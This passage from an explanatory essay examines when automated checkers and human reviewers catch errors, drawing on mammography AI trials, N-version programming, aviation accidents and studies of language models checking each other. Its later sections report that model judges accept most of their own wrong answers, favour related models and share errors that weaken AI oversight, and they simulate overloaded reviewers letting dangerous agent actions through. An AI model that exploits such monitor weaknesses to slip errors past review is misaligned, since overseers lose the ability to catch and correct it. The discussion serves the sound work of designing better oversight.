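CAD did prompt second looks, and the share of women recalled for more tests at the seven clinics rose from 10.1 to 13.2 per cent. But radiologists found 4.20 cancers per 1,000 mammograms, almost the same as the 4.15 they had found before, so the marks evidently led them to few cancers they would otherwise have missed. A machine that never tires is still of little use as a checker if its warnings are usually wrong or point to things people have already noticed.

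### The German safety net

Newer programs learn from large collections of mammograms. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, tested one at 12 German screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Their study, PRAIM, included 461,818 women and 119 radiologists.

In Germany, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms independently. If either finds something suspicious, they discuss the case with a senior radiologist in a consensus conference, which decides whether to recall her. Even with two readers, German screening found only about 70 per cent of cancers between 2011 and 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

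The program tagged scans that looked clearly normal, which were more than half of the total, and acted as a safety net for the most suspicious 1.5 per cent. The radiologist examined each scan first. If the radiologist judged it "unsuspicious" but the program had rated it highly suspicious, the program showed an alert with the suspicious area marked, and the radiologist had to accept or reject the suggestion. The table shows what happened to the scans at each step.

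| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Women whose scans at least one radiologist read with the AI software | 260,739 |
| Program rated the scan highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| Radiologist had judged the scan normal and saw the alert | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| Clinic recalled the woman | 541 |
| Doctors diagnosed cancer | 204 |

Radiologists rejected just over half of the alerts, so they did not simply defer to the program. About 1 alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis. Among women recalled after an accepted alert, 38 per cent had cancer, compared with 14.5 per cent of all women recalled in the AI group.

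The prevalence effect may help explain why the second look worked. Radiologists reading ordinary screening scans find about 6 cancers per 1,000. Among scans that triggered an alert after a normal reading, at least 91 per 1,000 showed cancer, so a radiologist has good reason to accept weaker evidence of cancer after an alert. In the earlier model, a reviewer with d′ = 3 who considers misses and false alarms equally bad, and sets the best criterion for each rate, would miss about 58 per cent of cancers at the lower rate and 23 per cent at the higher one. Real radiologists differ from this model, but it shows how a checker can help even if it reveals nothing in the image that the radiologist could not see.

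The safety net also came close to Doctorow's trade of 100 X-rays for 98. Scans that the program rated highly suspicious took a median of 99 seconds to read, compared with 30 seconds for scans with neither an alert nor a normal tag. Alerts appeared on fewer than 1 scan in 100, so the extra time averages about 0.6 seconds per scan. The mean reading time was around 50 seconds, so by this rough calculation the safety net slowed reading by about 1 per cent, not counting the extra conferences and tests.

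Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would have missed the 204 cancers without the safety net. That is certain only for cases that the other radiologist had also judged normal, because one suspicious reading is enough to send a scan to a conference. We can't tell from the total how many cases these were, so 204 is best understood as the most cancers the safety net could have added at this stage. Of the 204, 142 were invasive and 61 were in situ. Some in-situ cancers would never have harmed the woman, so finding them can lead to unnecessary treatment.

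In PRAIM's main result, after statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when they used AI and 5.7 when they did not. This is an increase of 17.6 per cent, with a plausible range of 5.7 to 30.8 per cent. Recall rates were about the same. The 204 safety-net cancers, about 0.8 per 1,000 women, could account for much of the increase, but the normal tags may also have helped by letting radiologists spend less time on easy scans.

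Radiologists chose scan by scan whether to use the AI software, and some used it for scans tagged as normal before switching to their old software for the rest. This left more cancers in the comparison group. Without adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with the AI software and 6.0 without it, a difference of less than 8 per cent. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for the program's predictions and for which radiologists read each scan. Several other methods gave similar results, but more than half of the reported gain depends on the adjustment. The researchers' affiliations include Vara, the company that sells the program.

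### The Swedish randomised trial

The MASAI trial in Sweden avoided self-selection by randomly assigning 105,934 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

MASAI tested more than a machine that checks people. The program also assigned scans with low or intermediate risk scores to one radiologist and those with high scores to two, and it helped radiologists detect suspicious areas. Radiologists may have found more cancers because of this help, because they took more care with scans rated high-risk, or because they had fewer scans to read. The trial can show whether the whole arrangement works, but not how much each part contributed.

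*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises the trial's earlier results. With AI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and made 44 per cent fewer readings. A higher detection rate can be misleading because some of the additional cancers may be harmless. The final analysis therefore counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. If screening finds more of the dangerous cancers, fewer should turn up in the interval.

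| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers was 12 per cent lower with AI, but the plausible range ran from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. Gommers and colleagues had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20 per cent, so they concluded that AI-supported reading was no worse than standard reading, but they did not show that it reduced interval cancers. The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 compared with 89) and fewer large or advanced ones (38 compared with 48). These differences are encouraging, but the researchers reported them only descriptively.

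Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so it can rise even if interval cancers don't fall. AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the additional cancers would not have appeared before the next screening. Doctors might have found some of them at that screening, when they would have been larger, while others might never have caused harm. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, so it can't show how many belong to each group.

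Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, comes closer to testing automatic checking on its own. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes one of its arrangements, in which two radiologists read each scan without seeing the program's results, so the program could not influence their first judgement of that scan. If the program's score exceeded a set level, the scan went to a consensus conference even if both radiologists had judged it normal. This arrangement found more cancers than two radiologists alone.

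*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review from 2026, reports two further comparisons. When the program in ScreenTrustCAD replaced one of the two radiologists, detection was about 4 per cent higher than with two radiologists. In AI-STREAM, a study in Korea, where one radiologist normally reads each scan, AI support raised detection from 5.01 to 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women without a significant change in recalls. The Korean result is especially relevant to the failure of CAD because both involve software that assists a single reader. It suggests that the quality of the software was at least part of the problem, although the two countries' screening programmes differ in other ways. The review advises against averaging the results of MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and AI-STREAM because the studies addressed different questions.

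### Who should read second

Some ethicists think the machine should go first. Wadden (2024) argues in *Naming and Diffusing the Understanding Objection in Healthcare Artificial Intelligence* that AI should read a scan and a clinician should then verify its conclusion. His main concern is informed consent, because patients cannot properly agree to a treatment if nobody can explain the diagnosis behind it. A clinician who has examined the scan can explain the diagnosis even when the program cannot, or can tell the patient why the program was wrong.

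Wadden also worries about what happens when a program checks a doctor. He cites the philosopher Thomas Grote and the neuroscientist Philipp Berens, who discuss experiments in which pathologists classified slides and some then saw an algorithm's analysis. In one study, experts benefited only when they were initially unsure, while novices benefited however confident they had been. Grote and Berens warn that when the algorithm is wrong, experts may needlessly doubt their own work and novices may rely on it too much. Doctors may also defer to the algorithm to protect themselves from accusations of malpractice, or because hospitals press them to. Wadden believes having the clinician go second avoids most of these problems, because the clinician then has the final say.

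But a clinician can have the final say whether the AI gives its opinion first or second. In PRAIM, the program gave its opinion second, and the radiologist still decided whether to accept it. Changing the order also would not remove the pressure to defer, because the doctor in Toro-Tobon's thyroid lump example has to justify overruling the AI whether its answer appears before or after the doctor's own. To be protected, the doctor needs a hospital that accepts reasonable disagreement.

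Going second also exposes the clinician to anchoring. Wadden expects second readers to use the first reader's notes as a guide, which could lead them to look mainly where the program has looked. He offers no experiment showing that clinicians catch more errors when they go second. However, the heart-sound trial provides little support for his opponents, since participants who judged each recording before seeing the AI's answer did no better than those who saw the answer first.

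That trial and PRAIM may have had different results because of when the AI's output was shown. Participants in the heart-sound trial saw an AI answer for every recording, and many of the answers were wrong. PRAIM's safety net appeared on fewer than 1 per cent of scans, and only when the program rated a scan as highly suspicious after the radiologist had cleared it. An alert could therefore lead a radiologist to flag a healthy woman, but not to dismiss a cancer they had already found. Colleagues then reviewed the case, and about half of the accepted alerts did not lead to a recall.

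Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel, whose work Wadden also discusses, propose a compromise in which a program may give a second opinion, but another clinician must also give one if the program contradicts the doctor. In PRAIM this would have meant sending the 1,156 rejected alerts to a conference as well. The conferences already considered 32,341 cases in the AI group, so the rule would have added less than 4 per cent to their work. It would also have shown whether radiologists were right to reject those alerts, which remains unknown. The rule would add much more work if the software disagreed with doctors as often as CAD seems to have done.

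### When people lean on the checker

A more serious objection is that people may work less carefully once they know a machine will check them. Wiener and Curry asked when operators start to use a warning system as their main source of information instead of a backup. They also foresaw that "smart" alarms, which suppress obvious false warnings, might become too complicated for operators to verify and so encourage over-reliance.

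Skitka's cockpit experiment supports this worry. Students with an automated aid could wait for it to announce events, and they missed far more of the events it failed to announce than students without an aid did. The German radiologists had to record their own judgement before an alert could appear, which made it harder to leave the work to the program. They could still have judged hastily and relied on the alert to catch their mistakes.

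A simple calculation shows how much leaning a checker can tolerate. Let m be the share of errors the person misses, q the share of those missed errors that the checker flags, and a the share of these correct warnings that the person accepts. The share of errors that escape is then:

m × (1 − q × a)

Suppose a person working alone misses 20 per cent of errors, and a checker flags 70 per cent of the errors the person misses. If the person accepts every correct warning, only 6 per cent of errors escape, and the person's own miss rate could rise to 67 per cent before the pair did worse than the person originally did alone. If the person accepts only half of the correct warnings, 13 per cent escape at first, and the benefit disappears once the person's own miss rate reaches 31 per cent. People who often reject correct warnings therefore have much less room to become careless before the benefit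 is lost. The calculation assumes that the checker continues to flag 70 per cent of missed errors as the person's miss rate rises, which may not be true if the checker has trouble with the same cases as the person.

The normal tags in PRAIM provide a rough test of whether radiologists lean on the software in practice. Radiologists who used the AI software found 20 cancers among 154,891 scans that the program had tagged as normal, or 1.3 per 10,000. Those who used other software found 25 among 107,164 such scans, or 2.3 per 10,000. At the higher rate, the AI group would have found about 16 more cancers. We would expect this difference if the tags made radiologists less careful, and Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge that such labels may exploit automation bias. But the numbers are small, and radiologists in the AI group sent normal-tagged scans to a conference about as often as the others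 did. Even if the tags did cause them to miss 16 cancers, far more cancers, 204, were found after safety-net alerts.

In colonoscopy, an AI checker can improve results while it is running but leave doctors worse at finding growths without it, so a hospital that benefits from the AI every day could be less prepared when it fails. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a randomised trial with 685 patients found that AI raised the share of examinations in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent. In the study of skill loss discussed earlier, the share fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent in examinations without AI after doctors had begun using it routinely. The two studies involved different doctors and patients, so the loss can't simply be subtracted from the gain.

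Nina Kottler, the chief medical AI officer of a radiology company, suggests watching for over-reliance by recording how often each radiologist agrees with the AI. She told Knowable Magazine that her team would talk to a radiologist who accepted 99 out of 100 results from a program that was 95 per cent accurate. Such a radiologist must have accepted at least four of the five wrong results. The test reveals less about a radiologist who accepts 95 out of 100, because they could have rejected the five wrong results or five of the right ones.

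Hospitals can also withhold the program's answer until the person has finished, as in ScreenTrustCAD, where a disagreement went straight to a conference. Radiologists who know a program will examine every scan after them may still relax a little. But they can't tell which scans it will flag, so they can't safely stop looking at any particular one.

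## When an automated checker can be trusted

Clinics used the first mammography software and the newer German program for much the same purpose, with very different results. A checker's value depends on whether it catches errors that the first examiner misses, whether people can cope with its false alarms, and whether it compares the work with a correct standard. These conditions matter more when one machine checks another, because a person may then never see the item.

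### Two checkers that miss the same errors

Suppose one checker misses a share a of all errors and a second misses a share b. If their misses are unrelated, both miss a share ab. More generally:

chance that both miss = ab + r√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

The correlation between the two checkers' misses, r, is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if the checkers always miss the same errors. The formula follows from scoring each error 1 if a checker misses it and 0 if not. The first checker's scores then have a mean of a, its miss rate, and a standard deviation of √(a(1 − a)). The second's have a mean of b and a standard deviation of √(b(1 − b)). The correlation r is the covariance of the two sets of scores divided by the product of their standard deviations. The covariance is the chance that both checkers miss an error minus ab, so that chance is ab + r√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b)).

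The table shows the results for two checkers that each miss 10 per cent of errors.

| Correlation (r) | Errors both miss | Share of the first checker's misses that the second also misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 19% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 37% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

Suppose two checkers each miss 10 per cent of errors, and their misses have a correlation of 0.5. The second checker's supplier could truthfully claim that it catches 90 per cent of errors, but it would catch only 45 per cent of those the first checker missed, which are the ones the buyer needs it to catch. A cruder checker that missed 30 per cent of errors would be more useful if its misses were independent of the first checker's, because only 3 per cent of errors would escape both, compared with 5.5 per cent. Buyers should therefore test a checker on errors that their own reviewers have missed.

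Two checkers can miss the same errors even if neither sees the other's results. Suppose 80 per cent of errors are easy, and each checker misses 1 per cent of them. The other 20 per cent are hard, and each checker misses 46 per cent of those. Each checker then misses 10 per cent of errors overall. Even if their misses are independent within each group, both checkers miss the same 4.2 per cent or so of all errors, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.36 between their misses.

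### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Software engineers once hoped that programs written by separate teams would fail independently. In N-version programming, which dates from 1978, several teams write a program from the same specification, and the system runs all the versions and accepts the majority's answer. In 1986 Knight and Leveson tested whether such versions fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

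Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all the programs on a million further inputs and compared their results with a reference program's.

Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 per cent of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 127 that Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates would occur if the programs failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

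About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four students, for example, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the programs used. The students also gave similar answers when they were asked which parts of the problem were hardest, which fits the explanation that some errors are hard for everyone to avoid.

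The 1,255 cases include some in which the programs failed in different ways. A system that compared their answers could have detected those, so the number of undetected errors would have been lower. Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the assumption of independence implies, not that it is useless.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They made 69 attempts with different combinations of agent system, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. More than half of those never failed on a million inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

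Many agents made the same geometry mistake. The specification requires a check of whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. The agents measured the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. The mistake appeared in programs from different agent systems and in all three languages.

Taking a majority vote among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. However, more than half of the first average came from one program that failed 10,469 times, which two sound programs can easily outvote. About two-thirds of the possible groups of three never failed. The rest failed about 416 times on average, which suggests that voting prevented failures from isolated faults but had almost no effect on failures from the shared one.

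### Errors that language models share

The same problem arises when an organisation uses one language model to check another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models, mostly to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

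*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. Some of this similarity could come from faulty answer keys, because two good models that both reject a wrong answer in the key will seem to share an error. The models in both studies are also old. But if the trend is real and has continued, a company that pairs the two best models on the market gets less protection than their separate scores suggest.

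More recently, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) similarly found that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. This comparison slightly favours the single model, since a user may not know in advance which model is best. Still, for 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but voting did not always select it.

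Voting does somewhat better for code. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. Combining five programs by majority vote raised average reliability from 88 to 91 per cent, which is 44 per cent of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30 per cent of the possible gain. Using different models helped much more than changing the programming language or the prompt.

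A different model can be a useful checker even if it is not independent. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that, on all seven of its benchmarks, agreement among models from different families was a better guide to the right answer than one model's judgement of its own candidate answers.

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested AI reviewers on 30 items (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) containing 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the model that had written the material, each in a fresh session, caught 42.7 per cent of the errors. One review by that model and one by another company's model caught 56.7 per cent. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. A cheaper outside model did no better than the original. These results come from a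 single author's preprint, and Song could not verify some of the records.

### When models judge their own kind

A model may also be more lenient towards its own mistakes than towards others'. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, had six models answer questions about medical images and then check their own answers in a fresh session. On average, the models accepted 71 per cent of their wrong answers.

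The researchers tested whether the models were simply lenient by having each one judge wrong answers from all six without being told which model had written them. The odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the answer was its own. A model that accepts 60 per cent of other models' errors would therefore accept 78 to 93 per cent of its own.

When Jin and colleagues hid a model's wrong answers and had it solve the problems again, it repeated the same or a compatible error in 79 per cent of cases. In a narrower check, the model first identified a visible detail that would distinguish its answer from an alternative, and then looked for that detail without seeing either answer. This reduced the share of wrong answers it accepted by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best method that only hid the answer. The six models tested were fairly small, so larger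 ones may perform differently.

Automated judges can also favour answers from related models. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four families choose between pairs of answers that they had not written. Each family's answers received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge of the same family than from the other judges. Much of this difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for how predictable the text was to each judge. A more basic flaw was that swapping the order of the two answers changed the winner in 55 per cent of cases.

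Concealing which model wrote an answer does not stop a judge from preferring its own, because the preference evidently does not depend on a label. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that medical judges ranked their own answers higher than outside judges did. Revealing which model wrote each answer reduced this preference slightly, by about 8 per cent, although one would expect it to increase.

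Shared errors can distort a judge model's scores even if it doesn't favour related models. Kim and colleagues scored models' answers by whether they matched a judge model's own answers. The judge counted a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake, and so overrated models less accurate than itself. It also marked down better models when they correctly answered questions it had got wrong. An organisation can detect this only by comparing some of the judge's decisions with answers established independently of the judge.

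### How false alarms bury the real ones

A checker that catches the right errors is still of little use if people ignore it. Suppose 0.5 per cent of items contain an error. The checker flags 90 per cent of faulty items (its sensitivity) and passes 95 per cent of sound ones (its specificity). Out of 100,000 items:

- 500 contain an error, and the checker flags 450 of them.
- 99,500 are sound, and the checker flags 4,975 of them.

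Only 450 of the 5,425 alarms, or about 8 per cent, are real. Someone who dismissed every alarm unread would be right 92 per cent of the time. The table shows how changing one feature of the example affects these figures.

| Change | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 450 | 4,975 | 8% |
| Sensitivity rises to 100% | 500 | 4,975 | 9% |
| Specificity rises to 99% | 450 | 995 | 31% |
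| Specificity rises to 99.9% | 450 | 100 | 82% |
| Errors become ten times rarer | 45 | 4,998 | 0.9% |

When errors are rare, reducing false alarms increases the credibility of an alarm far more than catching the last few errors does. In the bottom row, the producer makes fewer errors than before but the checker is unchanged, and more than 99 per cent of the alarms are now false.

An organisation could raise an alarm only when two checkers both flag an item. If both have the original accuracy and make their mistakes independently, 405 real alarms and about 249 false ones remain, so 62 per cent of alarms are real, but the pair misses 45 more errors than a single checker would. The benefit shrinks if both checkers tend to flag the same sound items.

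A less sensitive checker can stop more errors if people trust it more. If a checker flags 60 per cent of errors and staff act on 90 per cent of its correct warnings, they stop 54 per cent of errors. With a checker that flags 90 per cent of errors, they stop only 27 per cent if they act on 30 per cent of its correct warnings.

Clinicians often override alerts, as the German radiologists and the staff at UCSF did. An override rate alone does not show that clinicians are careless, because many of the alerts may be wrong. A hospital can reduce overrides by switching off alerts that staff nearly always dismiss, but it should first check what happened to the patients concerned. It can also choose software that interrupts only when its assessment differs strongly from the clinician's, as the German program did.

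The alarm's design can also be at fault. Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, criticised alarms that sound whenever a single instrument passes a fixed threshold. A low threshold sets the alarm off constantly, while a high one may leave people too little time to respond. In 1985 an engine on a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power. The autopilot compensated until it reached its limit, and the aircraft fell 31,500 feet before the crew regained control.

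Norman thought a human co-pilot flying by hand would have remarked early that the aircraft needed more and more correction. He wanted automatic systems to give similar feedback continually, although he admitted nobody yet knew how to do this well. Such feedback could reveal a gradual fault before it was serious enough for an alarm, but people would have to keep paying attention to it.

### What the checker compares the work with

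A checker can work perfectly and still approve an error if its standard is wrong. The scanner at UCSF confirmed 39 pills because the order was for 39. Software developers have several kinds of automated checks with different standards.

| Check | Standard | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type checker | Rules about which kinds of data can go together | The program does not break those rules, for example by adding a name to a date | Whether it uses the right data |
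| Tests | Expected results for chosen inputs | The program gives those results for those inputs | Other inputs, and whether the expected results are right |
| Formal proof | A specification in mathematical form | The program meets the specification in every case it covers | Whether the specification says what people meant |
| AI reviewer | Whatever the model has learned, plus any requirements it receives | Nothing for certain | Whether the reviewer missed something |

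A fault from Knight and Leveson's experiment shows how automated checkers differ. The program had to pass the coordinates of three points to a function, but a student entered the first point's vertical coordinate where the second point's belonged. Both are numbers, so a type checker would accept either. The fault caused 1,297 failures in a million inputs. A program with only this fault would have about a 77 per cent chance of passing 200 random tests, and a 95 per cent chance of exposing the fault would take about 2,300 tests. Because the program didn't meet its specification, nobody could have completed a valid proof that it did. An AI reviewer might have spotted the repeated coordinate or missed it.

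Tests are weaker if the same model writes both the program and the tests. An agent that confused the two circles would probably also use the wrong circle to calculate the expected results, so its faulty program would pass. Some engineers proposed doing without expected results by running two programs on the same inputs and assuming that they were right whenever they agreed. This method misses any fault that leads both programs to the same wrong answer.

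Formal proof comes closest to an independent check on a language model. People or models can write mathematical proofs in the programming language Lean, and a small program then checks every step. That program follows fixed logical rules, so it does not make the same kinds of errors as a language model. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that results without them could contain errors.

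When a manuscript comes with a Lean proof, mathematicians can concentrate on whether the formal statement and its definitions match the theorem claimed in the manuscript, instead of checking the whole argument. They still need to check the definitions because one may accidentally describe something that cannot exist. Any claim about all such things is then trivially true, and Lean will accept a proof of it.

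Few tasks have a standard this exact. For example, nobody can prove that a food bank doesn't belong in a travel guide. An AI reviewer can examine such work without a complete written standard, and it may help the people who remain responsible for the decision. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which AI-written critiques helped people find about 50 per cent more flaws in summaries. In the paper's own tests, experts outperformed the best models of early 2025 at finding flaws on some tasks. Models have improved since then, but an AI reviewer can still approve flawed work.

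### What is left for people to check

However good these checks become, someone still has to decide whether the specification matches what people intended. The missile specification did not define how to calculate a certain angle. The reference program used one method and some of the AI-written programs used another, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but gave different results in borderline cases. Ron and colleagues counted those differences as failures because the reference program was their standard. Only someone who knew what the missile system was supposed to do could judge which answer was better.

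Checking the specification is a better use of a person's time than reading output in bulk. One rule may govern every decision, so the time needed to check it does not grow with the number of decisions. The reviewer can also work through a few difficult cases by hand. If someone had done this before Robodebt produced any debts, using the case of a student who earned all her income before claiming benefits, they would have seen that its averaging rule was wrong.

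A person reviewing the specification can still miss errors, because they may share the assumptions of whoever wrote it and because a long specification can be as tedious to read as the output. Each change to the specification also requires another review, so a team that changes it daily could end up as short of review time as before.

### When a safeguard and a person disagree

A safeguard that acts on its own, or tells people how to act, also needs a rule for disagreements. Some systems can fall back on a safe state. Knight and Leveson describe Swedish railway signals that turned red when two programs gave different results. On the Airbus A310, a system that controlled surfaces on the wings disconnected itself if its two programs disagreed by too much, and the crew could fly safely without it.

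Boeing's 737 MAX had no such fallback for a faulty sensor. Its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was software that could push the nose down, and Boeing intended it to make the MAX handle like an older 737. In *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, Barshi, Degani and colleagues reconstruct what happened on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed in Indonesia in October 2018.

MCAS relied on a sensor on the left side of the aircraft that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and the sensor's readings were wrong. During take-off, the captain's control column began to shake, warning him that the aircraft was about to stall. Alerts soon followed that the left and right instruments showed different speeds and altitudes. The faulty sensor had caused all these warnings, but the crew had to work out for themselves which side was right.

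The crew did not know that MCAS existed. When they raised the wing flaps, they armed it, and it began to push the nose down. Pulling back on the control column would normally have stopped this, but Boeing had disabled that cut-off for MCAS. The captain used a switch on the column to counter 21 activations in a row. He then handed control to the first officer, who did not correct enough, and the aircraft dived into the sea. A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia the following March, although its crew had supposedly learned about MCAS.

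The false reading would have been less dangerous if MCAS had only warned the pilots. MCAS could also have compared the left sensor with the right one. Comparing two sensors doesn't reveal which is wrong, but a disagreement would have been a good reason to switch MCAS off and leave the pilots in control.

Letting a person overrule the system can be just as dangerous. In July 2002 a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo jet were on a collision course at night near Überlingen, in southern Germany. Both carried a collision-avoidance system, which directs one crew to climb and the other to descend. An air traffic controller noticed the danger late and told the Russian crew to descend, but the system's instruction was to climb. The Russian crew followed the controller and the cargo crew followed the system, so both descended. The aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board.

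The controller's order might have worked if the cargo jet had stayed level, and the collision-avoidance system's instructions would probably have worked if both crews had followed them. The controller did not know what instructions the system had given either crew. International rules now require pilots to follow the system when its instructions conflict with a controller's. That rule makes sense because the system exchanges data with the other aircraft and coordinates the two crews' maneuvers within seconds. The same rule would have been dangerous for MCAS, which depended on one sensor and overrode pilots who were keeping the aircraft in the air.

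## How to design monitoring that people can carry out

The air traffic controller at Überlingen lacked information that would have changed the order to the Russian crew, and being more careful could not have provided it. Many failures of human review likewise come from how an organisation sets up the job. The organisation decides how many items each reviewer gets, what the reviewer can see, and whether anyone measures how many errors reviewers miss.

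### Sending reviewers fewer cases

Escalation means sending a case from an automated process to a person for a decision. Escalating every doubtful case can fill the reviewer's day with harmless ones, even though it looks like the safest policy. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated this problem for an AI agent that runs commands and changes code.

A program called a guard gives each action the agent proposes, such as deleting a file, a risk score from 0 to 100. It lets the agent carry out low-scoring actions and escalates the rest. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action at first. After C reviews, each further review lowers the chance of a catch by 2 percentage points, until it reaches 20 per cent. If ℓ is the number of reviews so far, the chance of catching a dangerous action is:

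r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

By the 50th review, for example, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 has only an even chance of catching a dangerous action. Turan applied the formula to 125 actions, 83 of them dangerous, and varied how many the guard escalated.

| Reviewer's capacity (C) | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard escalates everything |
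|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

If the guard escalates too little, dangerous actions go ahead without review, but escalating too many harmless actions leaves the reviewer with little attention for a dangerous one.

Turan tested no people, and acknowledges that the result follows from the assumption that each review beyond the limit makes the reviewer worse. The simulated reviewer also never takes a break and never makes a mistake when fresh. The labels are debatable too, because when Turan had a language model label the actions in the role of three reviewers, the "pragmatic" one called 87 of them safe and the "cautious" one 45. Organisations should not copy the figure of 64 per cent, but the general pattern is believable because real reviewers also tire and run out of time.

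The formula also shows that better filtering has limits. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 would still miss about 37 per cent of the dangerous actions even if a perfect guard escalated only those 83. Two such reviewers sharing all 125 actions would miss only about 23 per cent, if the dangerous ones were evenly spread. An organisation with too many risky actions therefore needs more reviewers or fewer actions.

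An organisation can limit output by pausing the machine when the queue reaches a set length. This protects the time for each item but loses some of the speed the organisation wanted from the machine. If it limits escalations instead, output continues, but some errors take effect without review. That is acceptable only where the harm is small or easy to undo. A randomised crossover trial, *Clinicians need to review only half of LLM outputs* (2026), suggests that selective review can work for doctors who check a language model's diagnoses. However, diagnoses differ from an agent's actions, and reviewing half may not be right in other settings.

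### Planting known errors

To set a sensible limit, an organisation has to know how many errors its reviewers catch and when they start to catch fewer. It can find out by adding known errors, called seeded errors, to the stream of work, like the fake weapons in airport X-ray images. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) proposes planting errors in the output of AI agents too. A reviewer who missed some of them would get a break, a different task or retraining.

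Suppose a team plants 50 errors in a month and its reviewers catch 30, a catch rate of 60 per cent. In the same month they find 45 real errors. If real errors are as easy to catch as planted ones, there were about 45/0.6 = 75 of them, so about 30 escaped. In general, if reviewers catch a share d of the seeded errors and find R real ones:

real errors that escape = R × (1 − d)/d

With only 50 seeded errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be between about 46 and 73 per cent, so the number of escaped errors could be between about 17 and 53. Halving that uncertainty takes roughly four times as many seeded errors.

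The estimate is even less accurate if the seeded errors are easier to catch than real ones. If reviewers catch 60 per cent of seeded errors but only 40 per cent of real ones, they missed about 68 real errors rather than the estimated 30. Teams can reduce this problem by seeding copies of real errors that reviewers previously missed.

Seeding also changes the behaviour it measures, because it makes faulty items more common. In the earlier model of a reviewer with d′ = 3, raising the share of faulty items from 1 to 2 per cent lowers the miss rate from 51 to 42 per cent. If the team stops seeding after a one-month trial, the trial's catch rate will overstate the rate in later months.

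Reviewers have to spend time on planted errors, and software must remove every one before it takes effect, including those reviewers miss. The team should also tell reviewers promptly which planted errors they missed, since they seldom learn about the real errors they miss.

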